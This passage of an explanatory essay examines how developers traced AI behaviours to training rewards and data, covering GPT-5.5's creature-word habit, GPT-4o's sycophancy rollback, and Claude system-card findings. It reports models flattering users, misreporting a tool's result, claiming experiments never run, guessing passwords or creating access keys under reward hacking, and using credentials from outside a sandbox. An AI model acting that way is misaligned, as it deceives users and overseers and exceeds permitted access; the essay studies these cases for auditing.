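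The loop makes tracing harder because a fine-tuning example carries no record of the reward that made its wording common. An engineer who examined only GPT-5.5's examples would find the goblins but not the reward that led to them. Removing only the reward wouldn't be enough, because the model could still learn the habit from the examples. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026.

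GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it kept the habit of mentioning goblins. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction changes the prompt but not the model's weights.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after the Nerdy personality disappeared, but that shows only that people had stopped using the Nerdy instruction. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit no longer depended on the instruction.

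The investigation traced the use of "goblin" to a reward signal and a collection of fine-tuning examples, but not to an individual item or any weights. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the judgements behind the Nerdy reward. "Goblin" is also easy to count, like the planted QZXBT.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

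OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states firmly that the model became overly supportive because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, is more cautious. It explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

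OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

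Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward favours a sober answer about the business plan by 2 points, and two new signals each favour an answer calling it "superb" by 1.5. With either new signal alone, the sober answer still leads by 0.5, but with both, the "superb" answer leads by 1. Each signal would pass a separate test, and removing either one would fix the combined model, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

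The difference between the old and new versions is good evidence that something in the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Training a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes OpenAI names would give a much better answer. OpenAI reports no such runs. It identifies a reward signal as a probable contributor, but reports no attempt to find the particular thumbs-ups that had rewarded flattery.

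Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Thumbs-up rates were among the measures it normally used in such trials, and if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will favour a flattering model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

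A thumbs-up also contains less information than the preference pairs in earlier examples, because the user rates one answer without comparing it to another. As with OLMo 3's sycophancy, reading the items one by one might not have revealed the problem, since each thumbs-up could have been reasonable.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI's accounts rely on outputs and rewards. Anthropic has also examined its models' activations and reported the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities, tests and risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 combines sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs with a newer tool, the activation oracle. This is a copy of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to take activations as input and describe them in words.

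The oracle's descriptions can include unsupported details, so Anthropic usually compared them with other evidence. For example, given the activations at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme whose next line would probably involve a rabbit. It also suggested that the text might be a casual web page from 2015–2020, which nothing in the line supports.

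In one case, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the right answer. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's 492. Anthropic had suspected intentional deception because features related to deception were active, but those features became active only after the model had written 491. This helps explain one decision, but it doesn't show what in training made the model favour its own result.

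Anthropic did suggest a source in the training data for another behaviour. Earlier Claude models sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a company that exists only in the fictional scenarios of a 2024 safety experiment. Anthropic believes they learned this from the many experiment transcripts in their training data. The invented name makes this explanation convincing, as a planted trigger word would. But the transcripts were ordinary training text, not feedback, and the card does not describe retraining a model without them. An early version of Opus 4.6 also mentioned the instructions, though it refused to follow them.

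#### A wrong answer key

The card's most complete trace starts from a geometry problem. In a transcript from training, the model calculated that a triangle's area was 24 cm², wrote 48, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. After many rounds of this, it submitted 48. Anthropic discovered that the label used to assign rewards wrongly gave 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for an incorrect answer. Anthropic calls this repeated switching between answers "answer thrashing" and often found it on problems with incorrect labels.

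An attribution graph traced the final "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem. The activation oracle described the text as a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which competed with its correct reasoning.

Of the investigations here, this one comes closest to following one recorded judgement into one decision, because the label, the feature and the answer all match. However, Anthropic doesn't report retraining the model with the label corrected, so the error could have come from another source. For example, if the problem came from a website that also gave 48, the model could have learned the error there and the label could have copied it. The graph also identifies a feature rather than the weights that changed. Finally, the judgement was an entry in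 an answer key, with a distinctive number to look for, which a preference for a warmer answer about a poem would lack.

The card also compares checkpoints from different stages of post-training. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests, which often check whether the model agrees with a user's unsupported claims. Anthropic considers this consistent with its training to reduce sycophancy. But the model also received other training between the checkpoints, so the comparison alone can't show which training caused the change.

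### Guessing passwords

Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions on a computer without permission. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic listed these actions without investigating what in training had caused them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a partial explanation of what in training caused a related behaviour.

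During the model's training, Anthropic noticed that some computer tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password. Rollouts earned higher rewards if they guessed common credentials such as "admin" or created new access keys. To see whether this behaviour had spread to other tasks, Anthropic built login tasks without this fault in their rewards. Every production Claude model it tested tried to obtain credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic about 20% of the time.

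The test shows that the habit is general, but it is weak evidence that the faulty tasks caused it. Every model scored 100%, so the scores can't show whether this training run made the guessing worse. Earlier models may have trained on some of the same tasks, which would explain their scores, but the card doesn't establish this.

Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, the simulated settings for these tasks. About half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic had originally checked them with older models that weren't good enough to find the loopholes. It removed these environments from future training until it could improve them, and added new ones to discourage hacking.

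That remedy applies to later models, so the next release offers a rough test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a trial in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but other parts of the training may have changed too, and escaping a sandbox is a different task from getting past a login screen. To test the explanation properly, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the suspect environments.

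The September card also uses natural language autoencoders, which, like activation oracles, turn activations into text. In one conversation, the model claimed that a computer game strategy had won decisively in its runs, although it had run nothing. The tool's description of the model's activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Such a description can alert an auditor to a false claim that the visible answer presents as fact, but it doesn't show which training data taught the model to make such claims.

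### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone could notice goblins in ChatGPT, but only OpenAI could look up the reward scores. The same is true of the other cases.

| Behaviour | What outsiders could see | What they would need to test the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words | The models' answers | Scored rollouts, fine-tuning data and a run without the Nerdy reward |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Answers from before the rollback | The thumbs data and runs with different combinations of changes |
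| Writing 48 instead of 24 | Excerpts from one transcript | An earlier checkpoint and a run with the label corrected |
| Guessing passwords | The released models' behaviour | The training environments and a run without the faulty ones |

Developers have good reasons to keep some feedback and training data private. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users' conversations, and Anthropic's training data for Opus 4.6 included material from contractors, other companies and users who had opted in. Still, outsiders could test competing explanations of OLMo 3's sycophancy only because its preference data and checkpoints are public.

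Even benchmark results, which are simpler to check than data traces, can be hard to reproduce. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not repeat several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some depended on internal test software or on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The analysis found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Repeating a benchmark requires the model and the test, while checking a data trace also requires the training data, intermediate checkpoints and enough computing power to retrain.

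Developers give some outsiders early access. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing a pre-release version of Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research, but it did not look for the sources of behaviours in the training data. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had another of its models compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. That model rated the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two observations by outside partners that Anthropic says it needs their permission to describe. An independent auditor with similar access could also ask for the missing experiments, such as a GPT-4o run without the thumbs signal.
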